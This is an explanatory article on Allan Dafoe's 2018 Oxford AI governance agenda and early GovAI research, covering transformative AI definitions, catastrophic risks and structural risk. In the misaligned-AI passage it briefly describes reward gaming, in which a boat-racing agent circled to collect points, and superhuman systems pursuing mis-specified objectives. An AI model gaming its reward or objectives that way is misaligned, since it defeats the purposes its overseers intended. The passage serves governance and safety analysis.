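# The 2018 Oxford research agenda for AI governance and the first research done under it

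## The Oxford program and the origins of the agenda

AI governance is the study of how people can best manage the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence through laws, institutions, norms and agreements. In August 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set out the field's open questions in *AI Governance*, a 53-page research agenda from the University of Oxford. He sorted them into three clusters: the technical landscape (what AI systems could do, and when), AI politics (how governments, firms and publics will compete and cooperate over AI) and AI ideal governance (what people would choose to build if they could cooperate). Between 2017 and about 2021, a small group of researchers around him published studies on many of these questions. Some of the studies came out before the agenda, so it is unclear how much it directed the research and how much Dafoe was recording work his colleagues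 had already begun.

### The group at Oxford

Dafoe wrote the agenda at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made many readers aware of the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In 2015 his Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center opened to work on the policy side of the problem. The Governance of AI Program (GovAI) grew out of that center, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors, according to Creighton's article *Governing AI* (2018). Creighton wrote the article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funded GovAI.

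Before he turned to AI, Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale, where he studied why great powers fight and how reputation and honor motivate war. In a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world ...*, he said that AI had interested him since his undergraduate years and that he had planned to take it up once he had tenure. He used to reassure friends that there was still time, because machines could not yet beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players. Dafoe then contacted Bostrom and stopped waiting for tenure.

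In 2017 the host of a conference in Boston introduced Dafoe as a research associate who was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at the institute. By the time of the podcast, the group had a new name and almost a dozen people. Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists only five full-time researchers, plus a network of affiliates from places such as Yale and ETH Zurich who were often in residence. The two figures are consistent if the dozen included affiliates. Two recent hires, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, shared one and a half posts as project managers. The report also records the group's change of name from "Program" to "Center for the Governance of AI", although Dafoe had used the newer name in the podcast months earlier.

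GovAI was a small operation relative to the list of questions it had drawn up. The largest sum Dafoe reports for 2018 is £13.3 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker with a strong interest in risks from advanced AI. It went to the Future of Humanity Institute as a whole, and he gives no figure for GovAI's share. The Future of Life Institute gave $276,000. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund made a grant of $250,000, on which GovAI worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Dafoe thanks the Leverhulme Trust too, without naming an amount.

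### Governance, safety and general purpose technology

In the agenda, Dafoe defines AI governance as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". By "advanced" he means substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than the systems of 2018. "Governance" covers much more than what governments do. In later lecture slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) distinguished two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, governance is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. In the normative sense, it is a good set of such processes, which usually means one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. The agenda needs both senses because Dafoe wants to know how decisions about AI come about and how to improve them.

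AI safety also aims at beneficial AI, but deals with the technical question of how to build it. Dafoe treats the two fields as covering all the work that beneficial AI requires, with no overlap. For example, safety includes a technique that makes a system accept correction from its operators, while governance includes the commercial pressure on a company to skip that technique and a law requiring it.

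The two problems can be defined separately, but they depend on each other. In his Boston talk, Dafoe described a conjecture about alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. Alignment may not be very hard if developers have time to test the finished system, much as drug companies test a drug before releasing it, but almost impossible if they don't. On that view, success depends heavily on whether developers have the time and the incentive to run the tests, and a race between companies or countries could take away both. Dafoe claimed only that the conjecture was plausible. When a questioner objected that people have argued about the good life for thousands of years, he replied that the conjecture covers only a single person who knows what they want and tries to build a machine to pursue it. Whether people can agree on what to build is a separate question, which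 he considered hard.

In the first sentence of the agenda, Dafoe calls AI a "general purpose technology" without defining the term. He defined it four years later in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Such a technology must be a valuable input to many processes, economic or otherwise, and it must enable important complementary innovations. Electricity meets both conditions, because factories, homes and hospitals all run on it and many later inventions would be useless without it. His other examples include printing, steam engines, railways and computers. Such technologies tend to raise economic growth over the long run. They also move wealth and power between groups, and countries that fail to master them fall behind.

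AI is difficult to govern because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. In the interview for Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe compared AI with nuclear energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of the atom, relied on some steps in the nuclear cycle being intrinsically dangerous. A country has little reason to take those steps unless it is considering a bomb, so inspectors know which sites to watch. An AI system built for a harmless task can often do a harmful one with little change, so inspectors have no obvious site to watch. Dafoe also thought that nuclear energy was merely useful, whereas AI seemed on track to transform every sector of the economy. The incentive to develop AI is therefore stronger.

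### From the 2017 talks to version 1.0

The agenda's title page dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. Dafoe gave talks on the same questions in both years, and they show fairly well how the text developed.

In Boston Dafoe did not yet use the three clusters. He called the subject "AI strategy" and went through four topics:

- races to build advanced AI;
- the military effects of AI, for instance on the balance of power;
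- the position of countries that have no Google or Amazon of their own;
- governance, which ran from the algorithms that courts use in sentencing to the voting rules of a body that might one day decide how to deploy a superintelligence.

He also described work in progress, including mathematical models of technology races, measurements of different countries' AI capabilities, and surveys of publics and elites.

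*Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe's slides for a workshop on machine learning and security, ends with an outline close to the agenda's eventual table of contents. The slides are undated, but the latest sources they cite are from 2017. The outline starts with rapid and broad progress, the properties of different kinds of AI, forecasting, and safety. It then covers inequality, public opinion, strategic trade, and races, and finishes with values and institutions. Version 1.0 of the agenda adds a short ninth chapter on positive visions of the future. Another slide lists sample projects in AI politics: public opinion, relations between governments and the AI industry, China's AI landscape, historical cases such as nuclear power and cryptography, the balance between attack and defense, and models of races. GovAI's researchers later published on most of these.

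On 25 January 2018 Dafoe spoke at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The abstract of his talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), shares whole sentences with the abstract of version 1.0. In January the list of dangers ran from labor displacement to strategic instability. By August Dafoe had added "an AI race that sacrifices safety and other values" and changed "reinforced authoritarianism" to "reinforced totalitarianism". He had also renamed the third cluster. At Stanford, on the workshop slides and in the podcast, it was called "AI governance", the same name as the field. In version 1.0 it became "AI ideal governance", presumably to end the confusion.

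So Dafoe had settled the plan by January 2018 at the latest, though in the podcast, which came out that May, he still described the document as "in the works". Meanwhile, his colleagues were finishing papers that he could cite. The footnotes of version 1.0 include a March 2018 report on China's AI strategy by the GovAI researcher Jeffrey Ding and a manuscript on attack and defense by Dafoe and his colleague Ben Garfinkel. The first draft of the agenda, from July 2017, could have prompted both. The footnotes also include a survey of AI researchers from May 2017, which predates that draft.

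### Contributors, readers and disclaimers

Dafoe wrote most of the text. In the first footnote he thanks 39 people for comments, conversations and related work, and notes that several portions had substantial input from others, most of them GovAI affiliates. He singles out thirteen people for special thanks, including Dario Amodei, then at the AI laboratory OpenAI; Jan Leike, then at DeepMind; and Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project. The longer list includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and the political scientists Duncan Snidal and Kenneth Schultz.

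Those who commented on the agenda included people from AI laboratories, whose governance it proposed to study, and someone from GovAI's largest named funder. That is a reason for some caution, though the acknowledgments don't show what each person changed. Karnofsky's influence can be traced in one place, where Dafoe quotes his definition of transformative AI and then adopts a broader one, AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power.

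In the preface Dafoe gives six disclaimers, beginning with his choice of subject. He concentrates on extreme risks because he is writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already give priority to extreme stakes. Many of them, he says, belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He doesn't mean this focus as a claim that disaster is likely, or even that the extreme risks are the most important ones. He puts risks ahead of opportunities because they are often more urgent to anticipate, because markets are less likely to deal with them, and because many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. These reasons wouldn't persuade a reader whose main worry is biased hiring software, and Dafoe doesn't try to do so in the preface.

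He acknowledges that the document is long, dense and only an introduction, and that a newcomer to the field may need several months to get up to speed. He calls it "neither parsimonious nor comprehensive" because it can feel like a "firehose" of questions, yet a single sentence sometimes represents a large body of thought. It also goes beyond his expertise, and he invites specialists to write short reviews of the topics he has neglected.

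Dafoe's most consequential disclaimer is that he won't say which work should come first. He writes that he could make recommendations for a given individual, but he sees a vast range of work for the research community as a whole and thinks people should specialize according to their comparative advantage, interest and insight. He later suggests asking whether a question is important, tractable and neglected, but his simplest rule of thumb is to start with whatever interests you most. Still, he indicates that questions about international security may be the most important to answer, and that domestic politics matters less if AI with general, human-like reasoning arrives within ten years.

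The agenda is so broad, and does so little to rank its questions, that it is hard to credit with steering anyone's research. Almost any study of AI and politics would answer one of its questions, so a match between a later paper's topic and one of Dafoe's headings is weak evidence that the heading led to the paper.

### How much scholarship already existed

In the abstract, Dafoe writes that scholarly attention to the AI revolution "remains negligible", a phrase he had already used at Stanford in January. His own footnotes make the claim look too strong. By 2018 economists had written on AI, growth and jobs, security analysts at RAND and the Center for a New American Security had studied nuclear stability and autonomous weapons, and computer scientists had a literature on fairness in algorithms. "Negligible" is fair for the narrower question of how the world should govern AI far beyond the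 systems of the day, on which Dafoe could point to only two general overviews, Bostrom's book and a set of web resources from the Future of Life Institute.

Dafoe drew a similar distinction in the Wiblin and Harris interview. He said that economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones were taking transformative AI seriously. He also said that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought the subject worth pursuing, but that it fit poorly with the methods parts of their discipline prefer, because nobody can run an experiment on the future or collect data from it.

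Dafoe also writes in the abstract that leaders of governments and firms were asking for policy guidance. In an article published three days after version 1.0, Creighton quotes GovAI's Jade Leung as saying, "We don't have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Leung explained that much of the group's work still went into framing the issues and finding out where research was needed.

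## How the agenda defines transformative AI and its risks

The framing that Leung described included deciding which AI systems to study. Dafoe chose "transformative AI", which he defines in the agenda as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A system could meet this definition without thinking like a person or being good at many things. For example, a system that can only break into computer networks would qualify if it could upset the balance of power between states.

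### Radical change or a new industrial revolution

Holden Karnofsky had already used the term for something rarer. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reserved it for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

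- it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition;
- it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people;
- it is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

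Karnofsky's threshold is very high. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across the definition think it means something much smaller, partly because of all the talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. So AI could have effects as large as a world war's and still fall short of Karnofsky's threshold. Such AI would easily meet Dafoe's, since one of his comparisons is the "nuclear revolution".

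Dafoe expects AI to reach Karnofsky's threshold this century unless something interrupts its development, but he prefers a lower threshold for research. In a footnote, he says that a broad concept lets researchers learn from, and contribute to, the wider discussion of AI, most of which isn't about changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. However, it may also distract them from the largest impacts and dilute their efforts. His definition falls between what he calls "revolutionary impacts" and the "mundane reorganization of industries".

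One of his reasons is that large changes can start small. He writes that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Even inventors can be badly wrong about their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two built an airplane two years later. These examples support a wide search, but they also make it hard to say what to leave out.

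### What counts as "radical"

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that Dafoe never says what would count as a radical change. They compare four definitions of transformative AI, two of which are Dafoe's. In a 2019 report with Baobao Zhang, he described it as systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This is close to the threshold he had declined to use a few months earlier.

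Their own proposal starts from "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. They then consider how much of society the change affects and how extreme it is. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, the first version of the proposal, had two levels of change. The later version adds a third, for change within a single domain.

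| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Widespread surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity | Practical conversation between people and machines |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Automation of most jobs or much of science |

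Mass surveillance shows how much the choice of definition matters. Dafoe thinks search queries, emails, location data and face recognition may soon reveal enough about people's behavior and intentions to shift power toward whoever can analyze this data. A government that could find every opposition group while it was still small would have radically more power, so its surveillance system would be transformative in his sense. His definition only requires that AI "could" lead to such a change, so the system would qualify even if courts later restrained the government.

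Karnofsky also mentions surveillance, but says that whether it counts as transformative would depend on its effects. It might meet his threshold if it led to a lasting dictatorship over much of the world, but not if it only strengthened the police in one country. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put surveillance at their lowest level, but accept that critics could place it higher if it led to "robust authoritarianism".

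The definitions agree much more closely about a system that automates most research. It would change wealth and power enough to meet Dafoe's definition, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would place it at their highest level if it sped up science as much as the industrial revolution sped up technology. Karnofsky's detailed definition is a little stricter, because it requires a system that can perform "all the necessary functions" of human scientists. A system that did nine-tenths of the work and left the rest to people would not meet that requirement, but it could still meet his rough definition. The detailed definition also depends on what people later credit the resulting technology with, so nobody could be certain that a system met it on the day it started work. Dafoe's definition uses the word "could", so people can apply it in advance, but they have to guess at the system's potential.

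A vague threshold matters more in forecasts than in choosing what to study, where including a doubtful case only wastes some effort. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Dafoe writes that experts see about a 10% chance within ten years, and 25% within twenty, of AI capabilities that could radically transform welfare, wealth or power. But according to his footnote, these figures come from a survey question about AI that is better than all humans at all tasks, which is a much harder milestone than the one in his own definition. If the experts were right, transformative AI in his sense was more likely than his figures suggest.

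People still used the term in both senses in 2025. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has kept Muehlhauser's explanation of the strict definition on its website, with a note that some older content may be outdated. Students in an autumn 2025 course on AI governance received a copy of the handbook chapter in whose abstract Dafoe calls AI "a transformative technology", a general description with no threshold. A reader in 2026 therefore has to check which scale of change a writer means before comparing claims about when transformative AI will arrive.

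### The laboratory scenario

Dafoe motivates the agenda with a scenario that he calls hypothetical and urgent, "though not implausible". It is set one year in the future, when a leading AI laboratory sees signs of profound progress and concludes that, with a big push, it will probably have superhuman capabilities in "strategic domains" within 6 to 24 months. His examples include lie detection, cyber-operations, intelligence analysis, persuasion, engineering and AI research.

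The laboratory would know roughly what was coming, but not which capabilities would arrive first or whether several small ones would combine into something much more powerful. For instance, a lie detector and a map of everyone's social contacts would be more useful to a secret police force together than apart. The laboratory would also have to decide whom to tell. If it warned its government, officials might treat the research as a matter of national security and take control. If it published its methods, competitors could catch up. If it kept quiet and hurried, it might skimp on safety.

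That last problem is more serious if safety is hard to achieve, and Dafoe describes a very wide range of views on how hard it will be. Optimists think developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for 1 to 10% of the cost of building the system. Those in the middle put the figure at 10 to 100%, and the most pessimistic put it above 100%, perhaps far above. Suppose the push to build the system takes 12 months and safety mainly requires extra time. Safety would then take between a few days and five weeks on the optimistic view, and up to a year on the middle one. A laboratory six months ahead of its rivals would still have a comfortable lead after spending five weeks on safety, but would lose it if safety took a year.

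An international inspection agency would be difficult to design, negotiate and staff within 24 months. Dafoe therefore describes the problem of AI governance as preparing for such a scenario and for the other high-stakes implications of advanced AI.

The scenario assumes that the laboratory can see the breakthrough coming, and Dafoe's own story about Wilbur Wright is a reason to doubt that. He also allows that progress may be gradual, which would make it easier for governments to anticipate and respond, or sudden, for example if AI systems start to speed up AI research. Early preparation is most valuable when there is little warning, but also hardest, because nobody knows which capability to prepare for.

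### Four catastrophic risks

Dafoe then sets out four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe.

"Robust totalitarianism" is the risk that AI gives rulers enough control to keep power indefinitely. Lie detection, manipulation and constant monitoring would help a government break up opposition. Dictators have historically needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons would remove that restraint. A leader could also use these tools to dismantle a democracy from within. The danger depends on who controls the technology, since it could also limit rulers' power, for instance through surveillance that holds officials accountable.

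AI could lead to great-power war even if leaders were trying to protect their countries. A country might attack first because AI had made a first strike more effective, or because its leaders expected a rival to become much stronger soon. War could also begin inadvertently if AI made a crisis more confusing and caused it to escalate faster than people could manage.

Misaligned AI is the risk that people build broadly superhuman systems whose goals don't fully match human values. Dafoe quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values if that improves its score even slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible even though the system did exactly what they specified. In one harmless case, a program rewarded for points in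 a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect them. Dafoe thinks a misaligned superhuman system could cause human extinction, and that the danger is greater if developers are racing to build one.

"Value erosion from competition" is slower. Each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately values and what would make it richer or more powerful. For example, countries that let AI systems make military and economic decisions might grow faster than those that insist on human control. Countries that valued human control would then give it up little by little, until none had any left, even though none had wanted that. This is the most speculative of the four. States and firms have always competed, and many values that put their holders at a disadvantage have survived, so the argument requires AI to make that disadvantage much larger than it has been.

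As Dafoe describes the risks, only misalignment requires broadly superhuman AI. He writes that political dynamics could cause a catastrophe, through war or totalitarianism, well before AI reaches human level. This is probably the best argument for his broad definition, because researchers who waited for AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's could miss two of his four risks.

### Externalities and institutions

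According to Dafoe, all four risks can be understood as negative externalities, an economist's term for harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He compares the problem to corporate scandals such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which firms pursued profit at the public's expense despite regulators and the common sense of people inside the firms.

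The incentive Dafoe describes can be written as a formula, though he gives none himself. Suppose a laboratory gains *G* by deploying a system early, and nobody else benefits from the earlier date. Early deployment adds a probability *p* of a disaster that costs the world *C*, and the laboratory bears a share *s* of that cost. A selfish laboratory will deploy early whenever *G* is greater than *psC*, but doing so makes sense for the world as a whole only if *G* is greater than *pC*. If there is a 1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster and the laboratory bears one ten-thousandth of the cost, its expected loss is $100 million. It would therefore deploy early for a gain of $10 billion, even though the expected harm to the world is $1 trillion.

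The usual remedies for externalities work poorly for the risks of transformative AI. A court can't collect damages after human extinction, and no company could pay for the damage from a nuclear war. One country's regulator has no authority over laboratories in another. Future generations would bear much of the loss but can't vote or bargain today.

Dafoe concludes that building the right institutions, which for him include norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with the risks. Without them, he says, it might take a "technical miracle" to get through the transition safely.

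The claim that institutions are necessary is strongest for totalitarianism and war. A technical solution to alignment wouldn't prevent them, since a perfectly obedient AI system could serve a dictator or help a general plan a first strike. The claim is weaker for misalignment, because if the optimists are right that safety costs only a few percent, many companies might pay for it without new institutions. Dafoe also describes a view that safety is moderately expensive but companies have good reasons to invest in it anyway, because they don't want their products to fail, just as an engineering firm doesn't want its bridges to collapse.

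The pattern is reversed for whether good institutions would be sufficient. They could nearly eliminate the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, because that risk is largely about who holds power, but they can't guarantee that anyone will discover how to align a superhuman system. They can fund research and stop laboratories from deploying too early, but if alignment is nearly impossible, they would have to keep preventing deployment, perhaps for a very long time.

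If Dafoe replied that the "right" institutions could do that, his claim would be close to true by definition, because any institution that failed would not have been the right one. Later in the agenda, he suggests a more useful version, that great caution before deployment may be close to necessary and sufficient for safety and alignment. Institutions would then matter because they let developers be cautious without losing to less careful rivals. Researchers have separately used formal models to study how much danger a close race adds.

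### From systemic to structural risk

If the risks are externalities, a catastrophe can happen without anyone intending harm or any system malfunctioning. Dafoe makes this point only briefly, in the agenda's chapter on AI safety. He contrasts accident risks, which come from a particular system behaving badly, with "AI systemic risks", which can emerge from many agents competing and cooperating. He calls the systemic perspective relatively neglected. His example is an inadvertent nuclear war that happens because AI changes the strategic situation before countries have developed the understandings and norms to cope with it.

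Six months later, Dafoe expanded this paragraph into an article with Remco Zwetsloot, a Yale doctoral student and GovAI affiliate whom he had singled out for thanks in the agenda. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) renamed the idea "structural risk". They argue that analysts who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents look only at the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then concentrate on punishing culprits and improving engineering, and miss earlier opportunities to intervene.

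Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways before the First World War as their historical example. On one prominent interpretation, governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all because railway timetables interlocked, and this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it is common.

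They describe effects in two directions. AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, relies on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one country track its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system was involved in the fighting.

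Existing structures, such as competition between companies, can also make AI more dangerous. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that overly sensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

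Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would remain much the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, policymakers should look at the incentives. They compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, instead of what set it off. Within a country, a legislature or regulator can often change the incentives. There is no comparable authority between countries, so governments need shared norms or institutions. For these to work, governments have to agree on the problem and on what counts as a violation, be able to monitor compliance, and be willing to punish violations. Even then success isn't guaranteed, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases in which countries did cooperate.

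*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written in collaboration with Jess Whittlestone, draws most of its points from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Structural risks can be hard to separate from accidents and misuse, though. The Uber crash was an accident that also had a structural cause, and the engineers who disabled the brakes were arguably negligent. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligence between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was at fault. Calling a risk structural could therefore excuse people who deserve some of the blame. It seems better to look for structural causes in every case than to treat structural risk as a third category alongside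 accident and misuse.

### Extreme risks and present harms

Another objection is that Dafoe's focus on extreme risks draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes critics who call fears about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some researchers have replied that the extreme risks matter far more than present ones.

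Dafoe's agenda covers several problems that already existed in 2018, including surveillance, inequality, autonomous weapons and political influence campaigns. He describes many near-term security problems as "lite" versions of later ones, so solutions to the near-term problems could serve as a foundation for solving the later ones.

But he tends to value present problems for what they can teach about the future. For example, when Google's software labeled photos of Black people as "gorillas", the company responded by removing the label. He argues that such patches won't scale to more advanced systems. Someone who cares mainly about racial bias would say that the insult was the problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone report the accusation that work on extreme risks takes money or attention from people focused on problems like racial bias, but they don't try to measure whether it does.

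Their own argument is that "near-term" and "long-term" are poor names for the two sides, because people use them to mix up four different choices:

- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future;
- certainty: whether to prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones;
- extremity: whether to give priority to the largest possible effects.

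Each of these choices is a matter of degree, and a position on one doesn't determine the position on another. Today's surveillance systems could change norms about privacy for generations, which would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone plot research groups on the first two choices and find that GovAI works mostly on long-term impacts but on the whole range of capabilities. Calling it a "long-term" group would hide that range. Prunkl was at the Future of Humanity Institute, so their placement of GovAI isn't quite an outsider's view, but it fits the contents of the agenda.

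The confusion has also led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom's warnings with survey data showing that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

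Clearer labels don't settle that disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that the four choices are connected, since studying the most extreme effects may require accepting more speculation. Dafoe openly accepts that speculation. A critic can understand his position and still think that harm that is certain to affect people alive today deserves more effort than a catastrophe that may not happen.

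It is also unclear which harms belong on which side. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias out of their levels of transformative AI because they consider such problems largely reversible. Yet in her paper with Prunkl, Whittlestone asks whether injustices from current algorithms could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences" for inequality. If they could, some of the harms that critics accuse Dafoe of neglecting would count as transformative under the test she and Gruetzemacher use.

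## The three clusters of questions and how they fit together

Dafoe's three clusters are the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance. They differ in what a researcher has to find out, and therefore in the training that helps. Dafoe doesn't sort his questions by type of risk or by whether a harm is near or distant, so a researcher worried about AI-enabled dictatorship will find relevant questions in all three clusters. He expects researchers to have the most to discuss with others in the same cluster, but he also thinks most work will have to draw on the other two.

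### Building a city

Dafoe explains the division by comparing AI governance to building a new city. The technical landscape is like the study of materials, since builders need to know the price and strength of steel, and how both are changing, before they decide what to build. Politics is about the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may all end up worse off unless they cooperate. Ideal governance is like the master plan, which sets out the infrastructure, laws and norms that would make the best city, so that people have something to agree on.

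Most practical problems raise questions from all three clusters. Suppose two countries want to agree not to deploy powerful AI systems until they pass safety tests. Technical researchers would have to find out whether an inspector can recognize a safe system without learning how to copy it. Dafoe wonders whether engineers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could check the objectives while the system's makers kept most of their technical secrets. Political scientists would have to work out whether either government would gain by cheating. People working on ideal governance would ask who should appoint the inspectors and whose interests they should represent.

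Work on ideal governance can also affect work on the technical landscape and AI politics. Under ideal governance, Dafoe asks which AI capabilities could help prevent new extreme risks without taking away too much freedom, and how to make them more likely. That gives engineers something to aim for. He also thinks powerful actors will cooperate more readily today if they can see a long-term plan compatible with their interests.

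The comparison with steel is misleading in one respect, because governments and companies largely determine how fast AI improves, while the builders of one city hardly affect the price of steel. If two countries begin to race, they will probably spend more on research, and forecasts that assumed the old budgets will be wrong. Dafoe allows for this by including in the politics cluster the question of how powerful actors' policies affect AI development. Unlike most cities, the world also has no government that can approve and enforce a plan.

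The table of contents gives the clusters very different amounts of space.

| Cluster | Pages | Chapters | Expertise Dafoe asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | About 19 | Technical possibilities; AI progress; AI safety | AI, economic modeling, forecasting, history of technology |
| AI politics | About 14 | Domestic politics; international political economy; international security | Domestic politics, international relations, national security |
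| AI ideal governance | About 4 | Values; institutions; positive visions | Ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture, religion, political science |

The safety chapter alone is about nine pages long, more than twice the length of the whole ideal governance cluster, even though Dafoe treats AI safety as a separate field. Footnotes citing computer science papers fill a good part of those pages, so the page count somewhat exaggerates the difference.

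Dafoe admits that ideal governance is the least developed cluster, both in his document and among the people working on AI governance. This may be partly because political scientists already have a large literature on constitutions, voting rules and limits on power. He wants the field to learn from them and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance".

The page counts are also a poor guide to what GovAI's researchers worked on. Dafoe said in a seminar recorded by the University of Oxford that most of their work to date had been in politics.

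### How the division changed

Dafoe renamed the third cluster "AI ideal governance" and somewhat changed its question. In the Stanford abstract of January 2018, published by CISAC, he asked what options were available for global governance and which of them people should work toward. An answer to that would begin with what governments might accept. In the agenda, he asks what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, which initially sets aside the difficulty of getting them to cooperate. He used much the same wording in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, where the cluster still had its old name, so he may have changed the question first and the name later to match.

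The scope of the technical cluster changed too. At Stanford it included the likely consequences of AI and the best ways to address its externalities. Dafoe describes all four of his catastrophic risks as externalities, so this scope would have put much of the subject into one cluster. In the agenda, the technical landscape covers only inputs, possibilities and constraints, and consequences such as unemployment come under politics.

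Dafoe's 2019 lecture slides add a fourth part, "policy", after ideal governance and define it as "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions". The order of the slides suggests that he put a general list of aims for AI policy under ideal governance, and the Windfall Clause, a specific proposal for companies to share enormous profits, under policy. At the University of Oxford seminar, he said that the agenda itself had four categories, the last being near-term recommendations to universities, governments, international bodies, laboratories and firms.

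Version 1.0 of the agenda has only three clusters, but its chapter on the technical landscape opens by describing work on that topic as a foundation for the study of "AI politics, ideal governance, and policy". There is no policy chapter. Dafoe may have cut one or planned to write one later.

Without it, the agenda has little to offer someone who accepts the master plan and wants to know what to build first. Dafoe recognizes the difficulty. He writes that if somebody found an appealing and self-enforcing model of AI governance, the problem would reduce to one of sequencing, or how to get from the present to that future. But he says almost nothing about how to do this. For example, he calls an international agency that sets safety standards "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". A minister who agreed would still need to know which countries to approach, whether an existing body could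 do the job, and what to offer governments that refused. None of the three clusters clearly covers these questions.

One defense of the omission is that GovAI wasn't ready to recommend policies. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the group had glimpsed some recommendations, but that these needed a lot more work before anyone should advocate for them. Publishing them early could have done harm if governments had adopted bad ideas that were hard to reverse.

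Yet Dafoe also argues in the agenda that people should build good principles into institutions now, while the stakes are relatively low. For instance, it may be easier to agree on sharing future wealth before anyone knows who will have it. If early decisions are that valuable, near-term policy deserved at least a chapter of questions, even without answers. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, divides the field by type of work into problems, options and proposals, which leaves an obvious place for concrete policy ideas.

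### Routes to rapid and broad progress

Dafoe begins the technical cluster with the question of whether AI systems will improve quickly at many tasks at once, because the answer affects whether some of his other questions are worth asking. If most transformative capabilities arrive at the same time, there is little point in studying their order, or in planning for a world where AI systems are much better at hacking than at persuasion.

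He lists several routes to such progress, "with some redundancy". They come down to six:

- Many tasks may depend on one common capability. Deep learning, for example, brought advances in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and games.
- Several powerful capabilities may arrive close together because they help one another or depend on solving the same problem.
- AI may need several inputs at once, so that supplying the missing one makes the others useful.
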